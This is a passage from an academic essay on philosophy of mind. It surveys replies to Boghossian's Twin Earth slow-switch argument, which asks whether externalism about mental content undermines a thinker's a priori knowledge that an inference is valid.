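Burge attributes this to what he calls preservative memory. When someone relies on an earlier thought, this kind of memory keeps the thought's original content through a causal connection to it. Peter has to remember one premise while he thinks the next in order to reason at all, and Burge thinks the causal connection to the first premise also preserves the concept used in it.

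Some of Peter's inferences do not need this protection. Gibbons distinguishes beliefs people have stored in memory from beliefs they work out when they need them. For example, you may have stored the date of your birth but not the season, which you can work out instantly. Gibbons thinks a stored belief keeps the content its history gave it. So if Peter learned as a boy that anyone who floats on water gets wet, and now recalls this together with Pavarotti's swim, both premises are about H2O. His premises are about different liquids only when he combines an old belief with something he has learned on Twin Earth. But Gibbons adds that people cannot tell by introspection whether they have stored a belief or just worked it out, so Peter would not know which of his inferences were at risk.

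Jessica Brown objected in 2004 that, on Burge's view, the content of an inference depends on the order in which someone thinks of its premises. Boghossian agrees, and his example of the remembered lake and the lake in front of Peter shows the problem clearly. The table below shows what happens if the first use of "water" determines the rest.

| Peter starts with | Concept throughout | "There was water in that lake" | "There is water in this lake" | "There is water in both lakes" |
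|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lake he remembers | water | true | false | false |
| the lake he is looking at | twater | false | true | false |

The inference is valid in either order, because "water" has the same content in every line. Changing the order of premises normally doesn't affect whether they are true, but here it does. If Peter starts with his memory of the old lake, that memory is true and his belief about the lake in front of him is false. If he starts with the lake in front of him, the reverse holds.

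Burge could answer that order matters with pronouns too. But a speaker who says "it" intends to refer back to something. When Peter looks at the lake and thinks "There is water in this lake", he is judging what he sees, and would judge it the same way if he had not just been remembering his childhood. On Burge's view, his judgment is true on its own but false if he makes it after recalling the other lake in the same piece of reasoning.

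People also do not always think of premises in sequence. De Sá Pereira (2019), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, quotes Laura Schroeter's remark that a thinker may form two premises independently and only later put them together. In that case, each premise has its own content before the inference begins.

Heal found the same difficulty within a single sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A switched traveller says that water is all he drinks now, but that years ago he drank water fortified with gin. The first "water" seems to mean twater, since he is talking about what he drinks now. If the second "water" has to mean the same thing, his report about the past is false. But we could just as reasonably start from the second "water", which seems to mean H2O, and conclude that he is wrong about what he drinks now.

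Sanford Goldberg has suggested guidelines that do not depend on order. Normally we should interpret a traveller's words by his present surroundings. We may make an exception if he has only just arrived, if his reasons for a belief make sense only given his old surroundings, or if he means to report a particular event there. Goldberg thinks that either of the last two conditions justifies an exception if the traveller, on learning of the switch, would reject the Twin Earth reading. But if we apply these guidelines to one premise at a time, Peter's memory will often be about water and his remark about the lake in front of him will be about twater, so his argument will still equivocate.

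Brown does not think externalists can rescue transparency. The review of *Anti-Individualism and Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports her argument that externalists who distinguish concepts in Frege's way must give up transparency of difference. She thinks this undercuts their reason for distinguishing concepts that way.

Ludlow objects instead that preservative memory turns good inferences into bad ones. Suppose Peter falls into some twater and thinks that water is wet. He remembers thinking the same thing years ago on Earth, and concludes that he has thought it at least twice. If preservative memory keeps the old content, he has had one thought about twater and one about water, and his conclusion is false. Kraay replies that the inference really is faulty, and compares it to the mistake of someone who sees Venus in the morning and again in the evening, and thinks they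 have seen two stars because they do not know that Phosphorus and Hesperus are both names for Venus. This may adequately defend memory, but it does not help Burge here, because it allows a single inference to combine a thought about water with a thought about twater.

De Sá Pereira argues that even if Burge is right, Peter does not know which of two inferences he is making. In the floating example, his inference is valid whether he starts with the concept water or twater. If he starts with water, the premises are true, but if he starts with twater, one is false, because Pavarotti has never floated on twater. A single inference cannot both have and lack a false premise, so these must be two different inferences.

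But Peter can know that his inference is valid without knowing which of the two inferences it is. In the same way, a student who has checked two proofs knows that whichever one comes up in the exam will be valid. If people's words keep their content whenever they reason, and Peter can rely on this without investigating it, he can know a priori that his inference is valid, which is the kind of knowledge Burge's reply needs. However, Brown's objection is a good reason to doubt that words keep their content in this way.

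### A false premise that Peter leaves unstated

Perhaps Peter is relying on a premise that he does not state. In Stalnaker's 2008 book, which Boghossian quotes at length, a man called John sees two ships in a harbour and takes them for one. He points first at the bow of one ship and then at the stern of the other, and reasons:

- This ship is an aircraft carrier.
- This ship is British.
- So, there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour.

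Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The inference seems to have the invalid form "a is F; b is G; so something is both F and G". Stalnaker suggests that John is presupposing that this ship is that one. If we add "a is b" as a premise, the argument is valid, and John's only mistake is a false belief about ships. Stalnaker says that people mostly presuppose something because they have not noticed that it might be false. He does not mean that John has considered whether there are two ships, or that John's brain contains a record of the assumption.

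Other philosophers have applied the same idea to Peter. One version, which de Sá Pereira attributes to Garmendia, adds a premise to the floating inference:

- Whoever floats on twater gets wet.
- Pavarotti once floated on water.
- Water is twater.
- So, Pavarotti once got wet.

T. Parent, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the debate, defends a similar view in a 2017 book. He thinks Peter tacitly assumes that his two "Pavarotti" concepts refer to the same person. The assumption is false, but a rational person can unwittingly reason from a false premise.

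Boghossian objects that people sometimes reason invalidly, so there must be limits on when we may add premises to their reasoning. Suppose someone infers that it has rained from the premises that the street is wet and that if it has rained, the street is wet. The inference would be valid if they were also assuming that only rain makes streets wet. But if we always added such premises, no one would ever commit a fallacy.

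Stalnaker suggests a reason for adding the premise in John's case. John would understand the claim "This ship is an aircraft carrier and that one is not" and would not think it contradictory. Peter seems to fail this test because he has only one word for the two liquids. All we could say to him is "This stuff is water and not water", with "water" meaning something different each time, and he would hear a contradiction.

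If we taught Peter about the two liquids and explained why philosophers think he has two concepts, he would accept that twater is not water. Boghossian denies that this shows what Peter was presupposing before the lesson. He imagines giving an incomplete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depends on the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture, which he may never have thought about. With enough teaching he would accept the conjecture, but it would still be odd to say that he had been presupposing it all along.

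He also thinks the reply is circular. We say that Peter made no logical mistake, because he was presupposing that twater is water. We credit him with that presupposition because, after instruction, he would rationally accept that there are two liquids. But accepting something rationally includes avoiding simple logical mistakes, and the original question was whether an externalist can explain how Peter avoids them.

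Stalnaker could avoid both objections by appealing to how Peter behaves now. John would count one ship in the harbour. Peter treats the liquid from his childhood and the liquid in his tap as the same stuff, and he would use an old recipe without worrying about which liquid it meant. The mathematician does nothing comparable with the Taniyama-Shimura conjecture. But people who equivocate out of carelessness behave this way too. Someone who knows both the reindeer and the zookeeper called Rudolph, but muddles them through inattention, also treats them as one for a moment. If that is enough for us to supply a missing premise, we will excuse the fallacies that people ought to catch.

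The premise also does not fit how Peter thinks. As the last section explained, he cannot deliberately think that twater is water. Boghossian adds an example from Schroeter, in which a person thinks "Bush smirks" and "Bush swaggers" and concludes that someone both smirks and swaggers. It does not seem an open question to this person whether both thoughts are about the same Bush. Peter would find it equally absurd to add a premise that the water in one thought was the water in the other. Stalnaker can reply that the premise belongs to the theorist's description of Peter and need not be a thought that Peter could have. But then it is harder to see why it should count as part of Peter's own reasoning.

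The reply also does not extend to contradictions, because adding a premise can make an invalid argument valid but cannot make contradictory beliefs consistent. So on views where the two uses of "Paderewski" have the same content, the man who believes both that Paderewski is a great pianist and that he is not still has contradictory beliefs.

Brown raises another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a regress. For the longer argument to be valid, "water" in the added premise must have the same content as "water" in the premise about Pavarotti. If Peter needed a tacit assumption to link his original two uses of the word, he seems to need another to link these two, and so on without end. Parent answers that the regress may be harmless, and may even correctly describe how people think.

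Whether he is right depends on what a tacit assumption is. If Peter had to take each one as a step before drawing the conclusion, he would never draw it. If a tacit assumption is only something he would agree to if asked, he can have endlessly many at once, just as anyone who can count would agree, of any given number, that there is a larger one. But assumptions of this kind do not seem to be what makes the contents match. At some point, two uses of a word must have the same content without any assumption to connect them.

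Even if these problems have answers, Peter still does not know a priori that his inference is valid in the way he thinks it is. He thinks his two stated premises are enough, but the inference is invalid without the added one. His counterpart who has never left Earth needs only the two stated premises. Peter cannot tell by reflection which of these positions he is in.

Peter may not gain a well-supported conclusion either, since he relied on a false assumption to reach it. Mikkel Gerken is more generous. He thinks Peter shows a kind of skill in treating his two concepts as one, and that Peter's conclusion has some support because this skill usually leads to true beliefs. But Gerken does not treat the skill as a hidden premise, so on his account Peter's reasoning is competent but still lacks the step that would make it valid.

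### Content that depends on who is describing the thinker

Stalnaker also has a more radical proposal. According to Boghossian, he finds something right in both Tye's reply and Burge's, but thinks the change is in the situation of the person describing Peter's thoughts rather than inside Peter, where they looked for it.

On Stalnaker's view, thinkers are things that can make their actions depend on how the world is, and that tend to act on how they take it to be. We describe a thinker's beliefs by saying which possibilities fit how the thinker takes the world to be. We use real things and substances to describe these possibilities, which is why content depends on the thinker's surroundings. When someone has confused two things, a good description may be hard to find. We then choose one that suits our purpose, and someone with a different purpose may choose another.

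In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter meets Twin Pavarotti and talks to him like an old acquaintance. To explain this, we might say that Peter has a false memory of seeing Twin Pavarotti in the lake. For another purpose, we might say that he has a true memory of Pavarotti. Both descriptions can be correct, because there is no further fact about which man he is thinking of. When we want to explain how Peter reasons, a good description will present his reasoning as rational. Stalnaker thinks some form of transparency holds for this reason, not because thinkers can inspect the contents of their own minds.

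Stalnaker complains that other philosophers treat the mind like a filing cabinet when they ask whether Peter has one folder labelled "water" or two. Boghossian answers that by "concept" he means a part of the content of a thought, not a word or folder in the head. His only assumption about the inside of the mind is that people can be aware of having a thought when they have one.

Boghossian does assume that there are facts about what people think that do not depend on who is describing them. He calls this Intentional Realism, and argues that Twin Earth would not show anything surprising without it. Even Frege would agree that what a person refers to depends on the surroundings, since "the tallest tree in this field" picks out a different tree in a different field. The surprising claim was that a person's way of thinking about a thing also depends on the surroundings. Boghossian thinks this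 claim makes sense only if people have ways of thinking regardless of who is describing them. Stalnaker may therefore be able to escape the puzzle only by giving up what made externalism interesting.

Boghossian also argues that the proposal is unstable. If the contents of Peter's thoughts depend on an observer's purposes and beliefs, we can ask what determines the contents of those purposes and beliefs. If they depend on another observer, the same question arises about that observer, and so on. If they do not depend on anyone else, at least some people have thoughts with contents of their own, and Stalnaker has to explain why Peter is not one of them. Stalnaker could accept an endless series of observers, but then it is not clear that anyone's purposes would settle how to describe Peter.

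This reply does not give Peter a priori knowledge that his inference is valid, and Stalnaker does not claim that it does. He says he will not defend the two transparency theses as Boghossian states them, and he offers no replacements. He wants only to show that externalists can still distinguish errors of reasoning from errors of fact. If he is right, Peter can describe both of his premises with the word "water", so that they match. But someone tracing each premise to its source might correctly describe the two premises as being about different liquids. Peter could then know that his inference is valid under one good description, but not that it is valid under all of them.

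### Confused concepts with no definite reference

François Recanati suggested in 2012 that Peter is too confused for his word "Pavarotti" to refer definitely to either man. If so, Peter has not used it for one man in one line and the other in the next, so he has not equivocated.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parent objects that Recanati's reply changes the example. Boghossian stipulated a slow switch, so "Pavarotti" definitely refers to Twin Pavarotti when Peter thinks about the concert. This objection is a little hasty. Boghossian can stipulate how long Peter spends on Twin Earth and whom he meets there, but whether Peter's words then have a definite reference depends on the correct theory of reference, which is what Recanati is disputing.

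The case of the two cousins is better evidence against Recanati. Gibbons imagines you standing a few feet from one Vinnie, with the other nowhere nearby, and asking, "Hey Vinnie, what time is it?" You are clearly talking to the man in front of you, although you have confused him with his cousin. If someone asks you the time five minutes later and you report what Vinnie said, you are still talking about him. It seems just as definite whom Peter's thoughts about last night's singer and his memory of the swimmer in the lake are about.

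But Gibbons allows that other thoughts are not definite. You might believe that Vinnie is a lawyer because you heard some things about one cousin and some about the other. Your belief may then not be definitely about either cousin. Peter's belief that anyone who floats on water gets wet could be like this, if he based it on years of swimming on both planets. So Recanati may be right about many of Peter's general beliefs, even if he is wrong about Peter's memory of Pavarotti.

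For such cases, Gibbons recommends the philosopher Hartry Field's approach to words whose reference is not definite. A simple way to apply it is to suppose first that the word has one meaning throughout the argument, and then that it has the other. If "Pavarotti" means the man on Earth, the premise about Lake Taupo is true but the premise about last night's singer is false. If it means Twin Pavarotti, the reverse is true. The inference is valid either way, but its premises are never both true. Peter therefore does not equivocate, but his premises do not give him knowledge of the conclusion.

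Alternatively, his two concepts might have merged into one. Recanati thinks of concepts as mental files in which people store information about things, and de Sá Pereira considers what would happen if the files for water and twater became a single file. He takes the merged concept to apply to what is both water and twater. The floating inference is then valid, but one premise is false, because Pavarotti has never floated on any such liquid. (He notes that Recanati does not clearly endorse this reply.)

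The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility, a concept that applies to anything that is either water or twater. Peter's reasoning would then be sound, because Pavarotti did float on water or twater, anyone who does so gets wet, and it follows that Pavarotti got wet. Even the inference about the two lakes would have true premises and a true conclusion. But the same approach does not work for inferences about the singer. One of the two Pavarottis once swam in Lake Taupo, and the singer Peter heard yesterday is one of the two Pavarottis, but it does not follow that this singer swam there.

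If Peter had a single merged concept for the two liquids, he could perhaps know a priori that his inferences about "water" were valid, because, as on the displacement view, he would be using one concept each time. If his concepts have no definite reference, he does not equivocate, but he cannot discover by reflection that the name he uses refers to no one in particular, and he would say that he knew exactly which singer he meant.

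## The reply that the thinker equivocates but is rational, or is unlucky

An externalist may accept that Peter equivocates about Pavarotti and that he could not have discovered this by reflection. They then have to give up something else. They might say that Peter falls short of full rationality through bad luck, or that fully rational people sometimes commit simple fallacies they cannot detect.

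Both options raise a problem for externalists. Boghossian distinguished bad reasoning from missing information by relying on people's ability to find simple fallacies by reflection. If Peter can't find his fallacy that way, externalists have to make that distinction differently or give it up.

### Logical luck

Two drivers recklessly run the same red light. One hits nobody, but the other hits a child who runs into the road. People judge the second driver more harshly, although neither driver controlled where the child ran. Philosophers call this moral luck, a topic that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in 1976.

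Sorensen (1998), in *Logical Luck*, argues that luck affects reasoning too. Some logical mistakes are unavoidable, which often but not always excuses the person who makes them. On this view, Peter is like the driver who hits the child, while the man who has had the same experiences but never left Earth is like the driver who meets nobody.

Faria takes up Sorensen's idea and adds a legal comparison. In the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir made a neighbour's old mine shaft collapse. The court found that the reservoir's owners had not been negligent but still held them liable for the damage.

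Neither comparison fits Peter well. The reckless driver had done something wrong before the child appeared, and Peter had not. The reservoir owners are closer to Peter, since they were careful. But the court was deciding who should pay for the damage, and people can owe compensation without having acted badly. So the case does not show that someone can be less rational through no fault of their own.

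Sorensen also argues that luck is a problem for everyone, not just for externalists. As de Sá Pereira explains, he distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic equivocation. An example of intrinsic equivocation is the argument that a thing's end is its perfection, that death is the end of life, and that death is therefore the perfection of life. Anyone who thinks about the word "end" can find the mistake. Extrinsic equivocation depends on the thinker's surroundings:

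- It is hot here.
- It is humid here.
- So, it is hot and humid here.

A passenger might think the first line of an argument, doze off, and think the next line after the train has moved on without her noticing. Her conclusion may be false of both places. Internalists have to accept that this can happen, so Sorensen thinks they cannot use hidden equivocation as an objection to externalism.

De Sá Pereira replies that "here" has the same meaning everywhere, roughly a rule for picking out the speaker's location, while "water" means different things on Earth and Twin Earth. So Boghossian could exempt words like "here" from transparency, much as he was willing to exempt names. Exempting them answers Sorensen but concedes that some undetectable fallacies do not make a thinker irrational. Boghossian then has to rely on his point that general terms like "water" are too common to exempt.

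On Sorensen's view, Peter's inference is bad reasoning because it breaks a rule of logic, whatever he could have known. Whether he deserves blame is a separate question, and his lack of information may excuse him.

Boghossian found it incredible that two men who think in exactly the same way could differ in their capacity to reason. Sorensen answers that individualists, who look only at what is inside the thinker, treat rationality as a matter of the thinker's intellectual self-interest. De Sá Pereira also prefers a more social standard. A friend who relies on Peter's conclusion about the singer will be misled, however careful Peter was. This is a good reason to call the inference defective, but a weaker reason to think that Peter is any worse at reasoning.

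### Ignorance that is no excuse

Faria thinks that stories about Twin Earth have distorted the debate. Whoever invents such a story decides what its hero cannot find out, so Peter's ignorance is always excusable. Philosophers on both sides have looked for ways to clear him, which Faria calls "exculpating moves". He says that in ordinary life, people are often expected to know better.

In one of his examples, he pets a friendly golden retriever in a neighbour's front yard. A couple of days later, he sees a golden retriever racing around the same yard and ignoring him. He concludes that a dog in the neighbourhood is both friendly and restless. But the neighbour breeds golden retrievers. Harry is friendly and calm, Barry is restless and unfriendly, and no dog in the neighbourhood is both friendly and restless.

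This fallacy is like Peter's, but Faria does not think it is excusable, because it was well known that the neighbour bred these dogs. He makes the same point about someone who leaves an empty glass on his desk, comes back from a haircut to find a full one, and concludes that it is the same glass. If his housemaid often replaces dusty glasses with fresh ones, he should have considered that this might be a different glass.

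Faria supports his distinction with an exchange from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which someone pleads "I just didn't think" and is told "But you ought to have thought". The owner of a run-down house may not know that the ceiling is about to collapse, but she could easily have found out. Faria says that in circumstances close to the actual ones, she would have had control over what was in fact out of her control, provided she was able to know about those circumstances. He admits that this needs a better account.

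His examples differ in kind. The man with the glass knows about the housemaid's habits but fails to use what he knows. Boghossian would call this mishandling information, so the example doesn't challenge his distinction between mishandling information and lacking it. The owner of the house lacks the information. She is at fault, but perhaps only for not checking the ceiling, and she may have reasoned well from what she knew.

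Faria's distinction doesn't count against Peter either, although Boghossian lists Faria among those who deny that Peter is fully rational. Faria says that how accountable we are for a fallacy depends on whether our ignorance was excusable, and Peter had no realistic way of finding out that anyone had moved him. By Faria's standard, Peter's mistake seems to be what John M. Collins calls a "brute logical error", meaning a logical error that is not the thinker's fault. Collins uses the term in an abstract in PhilArchive's *Citations of* list for Sorensen's article.

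Faria's 2021 book goes further and argues that people can be responsible for inferences they have no control over. García-Ramírez (2024), in *La práctica del lenguaje, el contenido y la racionalidad sin garantías*, agrees that things outside a thinker's control can affect whether an inference is valid, and that this casts doubt on how much control a person needs to be responsible. But he denies that it shows people can be responsible without control.

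### A reasonable mistake about one's own concepts

Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye defend Peter's rationality instead. In their 2012 book *Seven Puzzles of Thought*, they argue that a concept's origin makes it the concept it is. A thinker can easily be wrong about the origins of two concepts, so their theory conflicts with transparency. They accept the conflict and try to show that it is harmless.

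Sainsbury and Tye try to show why with their example of the two Rudolphs. In it, someone hears the argument about Rudolph's four legs and has good reason to think the name stands for one individual throughout. The argument is invalid, yet they say it would be rational to accept it, and even that rationality requires the hearer to draw the conclusion. They compare the hearer to someone who thinks carefully about what to do but does the wrong thing because of a fact they could not have known.

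They say the same about the man who heard Paderewski play. He wrongly thinks that he learned a new concept at the political rally. If this mistake is reasonable, he can also reasonably believe that his thoughts about Paderewski do not contradict each other.

Boghossian takes this to mean that a person can be rational in two ways, either by avoiding simple fallacies and contradictions or by rationally believing that their reasoning contains none. He objects that few people have the beliefs that the second way requires. Peter cannot deliberately think that water is twater, so he would need a belief such as "I express the same concept with 'water' in both premises." To believe that, he needs a public language and the concept of a concept. But someone who had never thought about concepts could be switched just as easily as Peter.

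Even if Peter has such a belief, we can ask what makes it rational. If he reached it by inference, that inference must either be free of fallacies or have the support of another rational belief about the inference itself. The same question then arises about that belief, and so on. Beliefs about concepts are also made up of concepts, so we can ask whether those concepts are the same or different. If only a further belief can settle this, Peter needs an endless series of beliefs.

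The example also differs from Peter's case. The hearer is interpreting another person's words and may need evidence about whom the speaker meant, whereas Peter is using his own words, and people do not normally need evidence about whom they themselves mean. The example makes Peter's mistake seem ordinary only if we know our own thoughts in much the same way as we know what others mean, which Boghossian would deny.

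### Treating two uses as the same

In a postscript to the paperback edition, Sainsbury and Tye concede that no belief, whether about water or concepts, can serve this purpose. They now say that Peter treats his two uses of "water" as uses of one concept, without believing that they are.

They add that people can be rational in not believing something, even if the idea has never occurred to them. It is rational for you not to believe that the book in your hands is about to explode, and it is likewise rational for Peter not to believe that someone has switched him. His behavior shows how he treats the two uses. For example, he would see no important difference between the argument about floating on water and the version that replaces the second "water" with "it".

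Boghossian traces this idea to a 1987 article by John Campbell. Faria credits Campbell with the regress argument against adding a premise to link two uses of a word. To stop the regress, reasoners must at some point treat two uses as the same without relying on a premise that they are the same.

Boghossian has some sympathy for this. He thinks that people who draw an inference must in some sense "take" the premises to support the conclusion, and that in deductive reasoning this includes taking the relevant uses to be of the same concept. But he doubts that Sainsbury and Tye can explain when a thinker is justified in treating two uses as uses of the same concept.

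Boghossian gives an example from Jon Stewart's satirical television programme *The Daily Show*, which showed a right-wing pundit complaining about America's "culture of dependence" and praising self-reliance. The pundit said that he had been on welfare and food stamps, and that nobody had helped him. He confidently treated these two thoughts as consistent, but he was not justified in doing so. (Strictly, they are inconsistent only if we add that welfare is a form of help, but Boghossian thinks this does not affect the point.) So it is not enough that someone is disposed to treat their reasoning as sound and has no evidence against it.

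Sainsbury and Tye could require that the reasoning still seem valid after the person thinks it over. Boghossian replies that the pundit might pass this test too. Besides, if an argument strikes someone as valid, they seem to be having a thought about it, and Sainsbury and Tye were trying to do without such thoughts.

One reply is that a moment's reflection could have shown the pundit his mistake, while no amount of reflection would have helped Peter. Boghossian says this reply assumes what is in dispute, that it makes sense for a difference between concepts to be hidden from introspection.

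This seems hasty. In his argument against externalism, Boghossian himself describes Peter as unable to find his fallacy by reflection, so Boghossian's opponents may describe Peter that way too. They can say that someone who commits a fallacy reasons badly if reflection could have revealed it, and merely lacks information if not. On this view, the pundit reasoned badly and Peter did not, which seems right.

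Under this proposal, however, two people could use arguments with the same simple invalid form, and only one of them would be reasoning badly. Boghossian's deeper complaint is that following the basic rules of logic would then no longer be part of being rational. The proposal would also make it harder to work out what people think. On Frege's view, if a rational person treats two thoughts as consistent, we can infer that one does not contradict the other. We could not safely infer this if the person might be in Peter's position.

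### Competence and presupposition

Gerken's view that Peter shows a kind of skill in treating his two concepts as one is part of a more general account of what reasoners presuppose. Struble explains the account with the example of Nina, who infers from "Bob is bald" that someone is bald. In doing so, she commits herself to certain claims about the inference, such as that Bob is an object and that "Bob is bald" is true only if he is bald. Gerken calls these claims inferential presuppositions, or "should-be beliefs". Nina need not have them in mind, but given how she has reasoned, she ought to believe them if she has the necessary concepts and considers the matter.

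In the same way, Peter presupposes that his two uses of "Pavarotti" refer to one man. This is false, but Gerken thinks Peter is still entitled to presuppose it. Peter is not to blame for missing the switch, and his ability to match up uses of a word is reliable in normal circumstances.

This avoids two of Boghossian's objections. Peter does not need the concept of a concept, since his presupposition is not something he actually thinks. There is also no regress of steps, because he does not have to presuppose anything before he can reason. He counts as making the presupposition because he reasons as he does. Gerken can also treat the pundit differently from Peter, since the pundit was careless and Peter was not.

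Struble objects that the presupposition cannot help to justify Peter's reasoning if it exists only because Peter has reasoned in a certain way. Gerken compares Peter to someone who hallucinates a vase and believes it is there. On Gerken's view, this belief is reasonable because the person presupposes that things are normally as they seem. Struble thinks the person's ability to perceive things explains why the belief is reasonable, and that the presupposition adds nothing.

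If Struble is right, we can drop the presupposition and keep the ability. On that view, people reason badly when their ability to reason fails, as the pundit's did, and merely lack information when it works properly but their circumstances are unfavorable. But Struble complains that Gerken never explains why the ability to match up words is reliable. If people know only from experience that it is reliable, they do not know a priori that their inferences are valid.

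### Transparency as a false ideal

Some externalists say we should never have expected transparency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan, Sanford Goldberg and Laura Schroeter are among those who might dismiss it as an illusion that comes from Descartes's picture of the mind, in which people have special access to their own thoughts.

*Concepts as shared regulative ideals* describes a train of thought about Macron, the French president, in which each thought simply appears to be about the same man as the last, and no evidence seems relevant to whether it is. Peter's thoughts about Pavarotti appear to him in the same way, which is why the illusion would be convincing, but they are about two men. So the appearance of sameness does not guarantee that two thoughts are about the same thing.

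De Sá Pereira argues that transparency is unreasonable even without externalism. Suppose you see a yellow cube and think of it as "that cube". Later you see another cube that looks exactly the same, in the same place, and again think of it as "that cube". He does not believe introspection can tell you whether you have formed one concept or two, even if the contents of your thoughts depend only on what is inside your head. Boghossian could exempt "that cube", as he could exempt "here". But the more exemptions he allows, the less rationality depends on introspection revealing every difference in content.

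According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Åsa Wikforss (*The insignificance of transparency*, 2015) and Brie Gertler think that transparency of difference may not even be enough to explain why Peter is not irrational. One reason to agree with them is that being able to detect a fallacy does not excuse committing it. If Peter could have found the difference by reflection and didn't, he would be in the same position as the pundit.

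Millikan draws the most radical conclusion. According to Struble, she holds that people could know a priori that they were using the same content throughout an argument only if content were transparent. Since it is not, she concludes that such reasoning always depends partly on experience. Recognising that two thoughts are about the same man would then be a bit like recognising that two photographs show the same man.

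This makes it hard to separate bad reasoning from missing information. Someone who confuses two Rudolphs through inattention and someone who has unknowingly moved to Twin Earth would both have made an empirical mistake about who is who. They would differ only in how easily they could have avoided it, which is close to Faria's distinction between excusable and inexcusable ignorance.

### What reason can do in a normal environment

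Struble suggests that an a priori ability to avoid equivocation only has to work in normal situations. Struble thinks Millikan goes too far in assuming that it would have to work in every possible situation, and that Campbell makes much the same mistake.

He imagines locusts that hatch every thirty years. Someone learns about them at school and acquires the concept of these locusts. Katydids that look and behave exactly like the locusts then replace the whole species, and the person does not notice. In time, the person's new thoughts are about katydids, although the old ones about locusts remain.

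Whenever this man thinks about the insects, he draws on the same beliefs, remembered images and things he has heard from others. In a normal environment, these would connect all his thoughts about the insects to one species. So when two thoughts draw on them and he has no evidence that anything odd has happened, in his reasoning he treats the two thoughts as having the same content.

Struble says that, in this way, reason gives the two thoughts the function of sharing a content. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood. The thoughts about locusts and katydids fail to share a content because the environment was abnormal, not because the man reasoned badly.

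Few mistakes about identity cause hidden equivocation. It occurs only when one thing replaces another completely and unnoticed, in a way that was not already normal when the thinker acquired the concept. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that look alike, and people have called both of them "jade". Someone who thinks jade is a single natural kind has a false belief but does not equivocate, because each use of "jade" covers both minerals. Strains of flu replace one another from year to year, but "flu" covers them all. Some nineteenth-century German psychiatrists believed that all mental illness was one disease, "unitary psychosis". There was no such disease, so according to Struble the phrase consistently referred to nothing.

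Struble argues that people are therefore entitled a priori to treat such thoughts as having the same content. Thoughts that draw on the same resources share a content in normal conditions because of the nature of concepts, so nobody has to learn this from experience. People may also presume that their environment is normal until they have evidence otherwise. Struble assumes that this entitlement is a priori too, and says his conclusions would need some changes if it were not.

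Krista Lawlor made an earlier proposal based on vigilance. Suppose a friend wrongly tells Ravi that jaguars are a kind of tiger. If Ravi checks the claim before adding facts about jaguars to his beliefs about tigers, and removes anything that later turns out not to belong there, Lawlor thinks he is justified in treating the rest as being about one species. Struble objects that people can check very diligently and still get things wrong. Ravi may know by reflection that he is careful, but he needs experience to know whether his ways of telling animals apart are accurate.

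Struble's own proposal distinguishes bad reasoning from missing information most clearly. Under this proposal, rationality requires thinkers to treat thoughts as the same when they draw on the same resources and nothing suggests a switch, but the environment determines whether the thoughts really have the same content. Peter met this requirement, so he lacks only information. He cannot know that his inference is valid, because it isn't, but someone who never left Earth might know a priori that theirs is.

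For Struble, a concept's normal environment consists of the aspects of the surroundings that help to fix its content, so "abnormal" here does not mean "rare". The British cook in Chicago may have left the normal environment for the concept chicory, although emigrating is not unusual.

### Only the form is in the head

In 2019, De Sá Pereira took a harsher view than Sorensen. He denied any real boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic equivocation. To show this, he imagined two English-speaking communities. In one, "end" means only an aim, and in the other it means only the conclusion of a task. A man grows up hearing his father say that the end of a thing is its perfection. He then moves to the other community without realising that the word has a different meaning there, comes to think that death is the end of life, and infers that death is the perfection of life.

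Equivocation is the textbook example of a fallacy that people can find by reflection, but Peter's results from a switch. De Sá Pereira believed that all concepts depend on the thinker's surroundings, so any equivocation could be like Peter's. He concluded that only "logical and formal abilities" are in the head. Peter can follow rules of inference, but which inference he makes depends on his environment, and he cannot detect this.

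The example shows that the boundary depends on the thinker, not that there is no boundary. An ordinary English speaker who knows both meanings of "end" can find the mistake by thinking about it, but the traveller, who uses the same words, cannot.

A thinker cannot apply a rule of inference without treating some thoughts as the same, and Peter's surroundings can make the thoughts he treats as the same differ in content. This complicates the simple distinction that De Sá Pereira's conclusion suggests, in which mistakes about form are bad reasoning and mistakes about content are missing information.

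In *The Role of Externalism in Unsafe but Rational Reasoning* (2024), de Sá Pereira still thinks that such reasoning is unsafe, but no longer thinks that this threatens rationality. He accuses Faria of making reasoning too intellectual by requiring people to be able to assess their own judgments. A three-year-old who mistakes his nanny for his mother may conclude that his mother was nice to him on both Monday and Friday. De Sá Pereira thinks it makes no sense to accuse the child of equivocating, and says the child tacitly assumes that the nanny is his mother.

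This brings back the suppressed premise and its difficulties. It is also unclear whether the example is a case of equivocation. If the child's word "Mommy" always refers to his mother, he has a false belief about who comforted him on Friday, and his reasoning is valid without any extra premise.

De Sá Pereira also points to a 2019 experiment with paper wasps by Tibbetts and colleagues. The researchers trained wasps on neighbouring pairs from a series of five items, A to E, then tested them on B and D, which the wasps had not met as a pair. The wasps chose B more often than D, as they would if they had worked out the order of the series. De Sá Pereira takes this as evidence that a simple kind of rationality is widespread among animals that cannot reflect on their concepts. Boghossian could accept this and still expect more from Peter, because people criticise one another, though not wasps,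 for self-contradiction. Stewart's audience did so when it laughed at the pundit.

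## Whether internalism about content avoids the problem

Boghossian's argument relies on the claim that living for years among lakes of XYZ has given Peter a second concept that he expresses with the word "water". Internalists can reject that claim. In their view, the content that matters for judging someone's reasoning is narrow content, which internal duplicates must share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* compares narrow content to the shape of a penny, which depends only on the penny. "Broad" content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, just as whether the penny is in someone's pocket depends on where it is.

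### One "water" concept before and after the move

Carrying Peter to a matching bed on Twin Earth changes nothing inside his head, and his later experiences there are just like those he would have had at home. He therefore remains an internal duplicate of the man who never left. If that man uses a single narrow concept whenever he thinks about "water", so does Peter, and if that man's inference about the two lakes is valid, so is Peter's. Peter's mistake is a false belief about where he is and what he is looking at.

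This would give Boghossian everything he wants, because Peter would merely lack information and would not have mishandled any.

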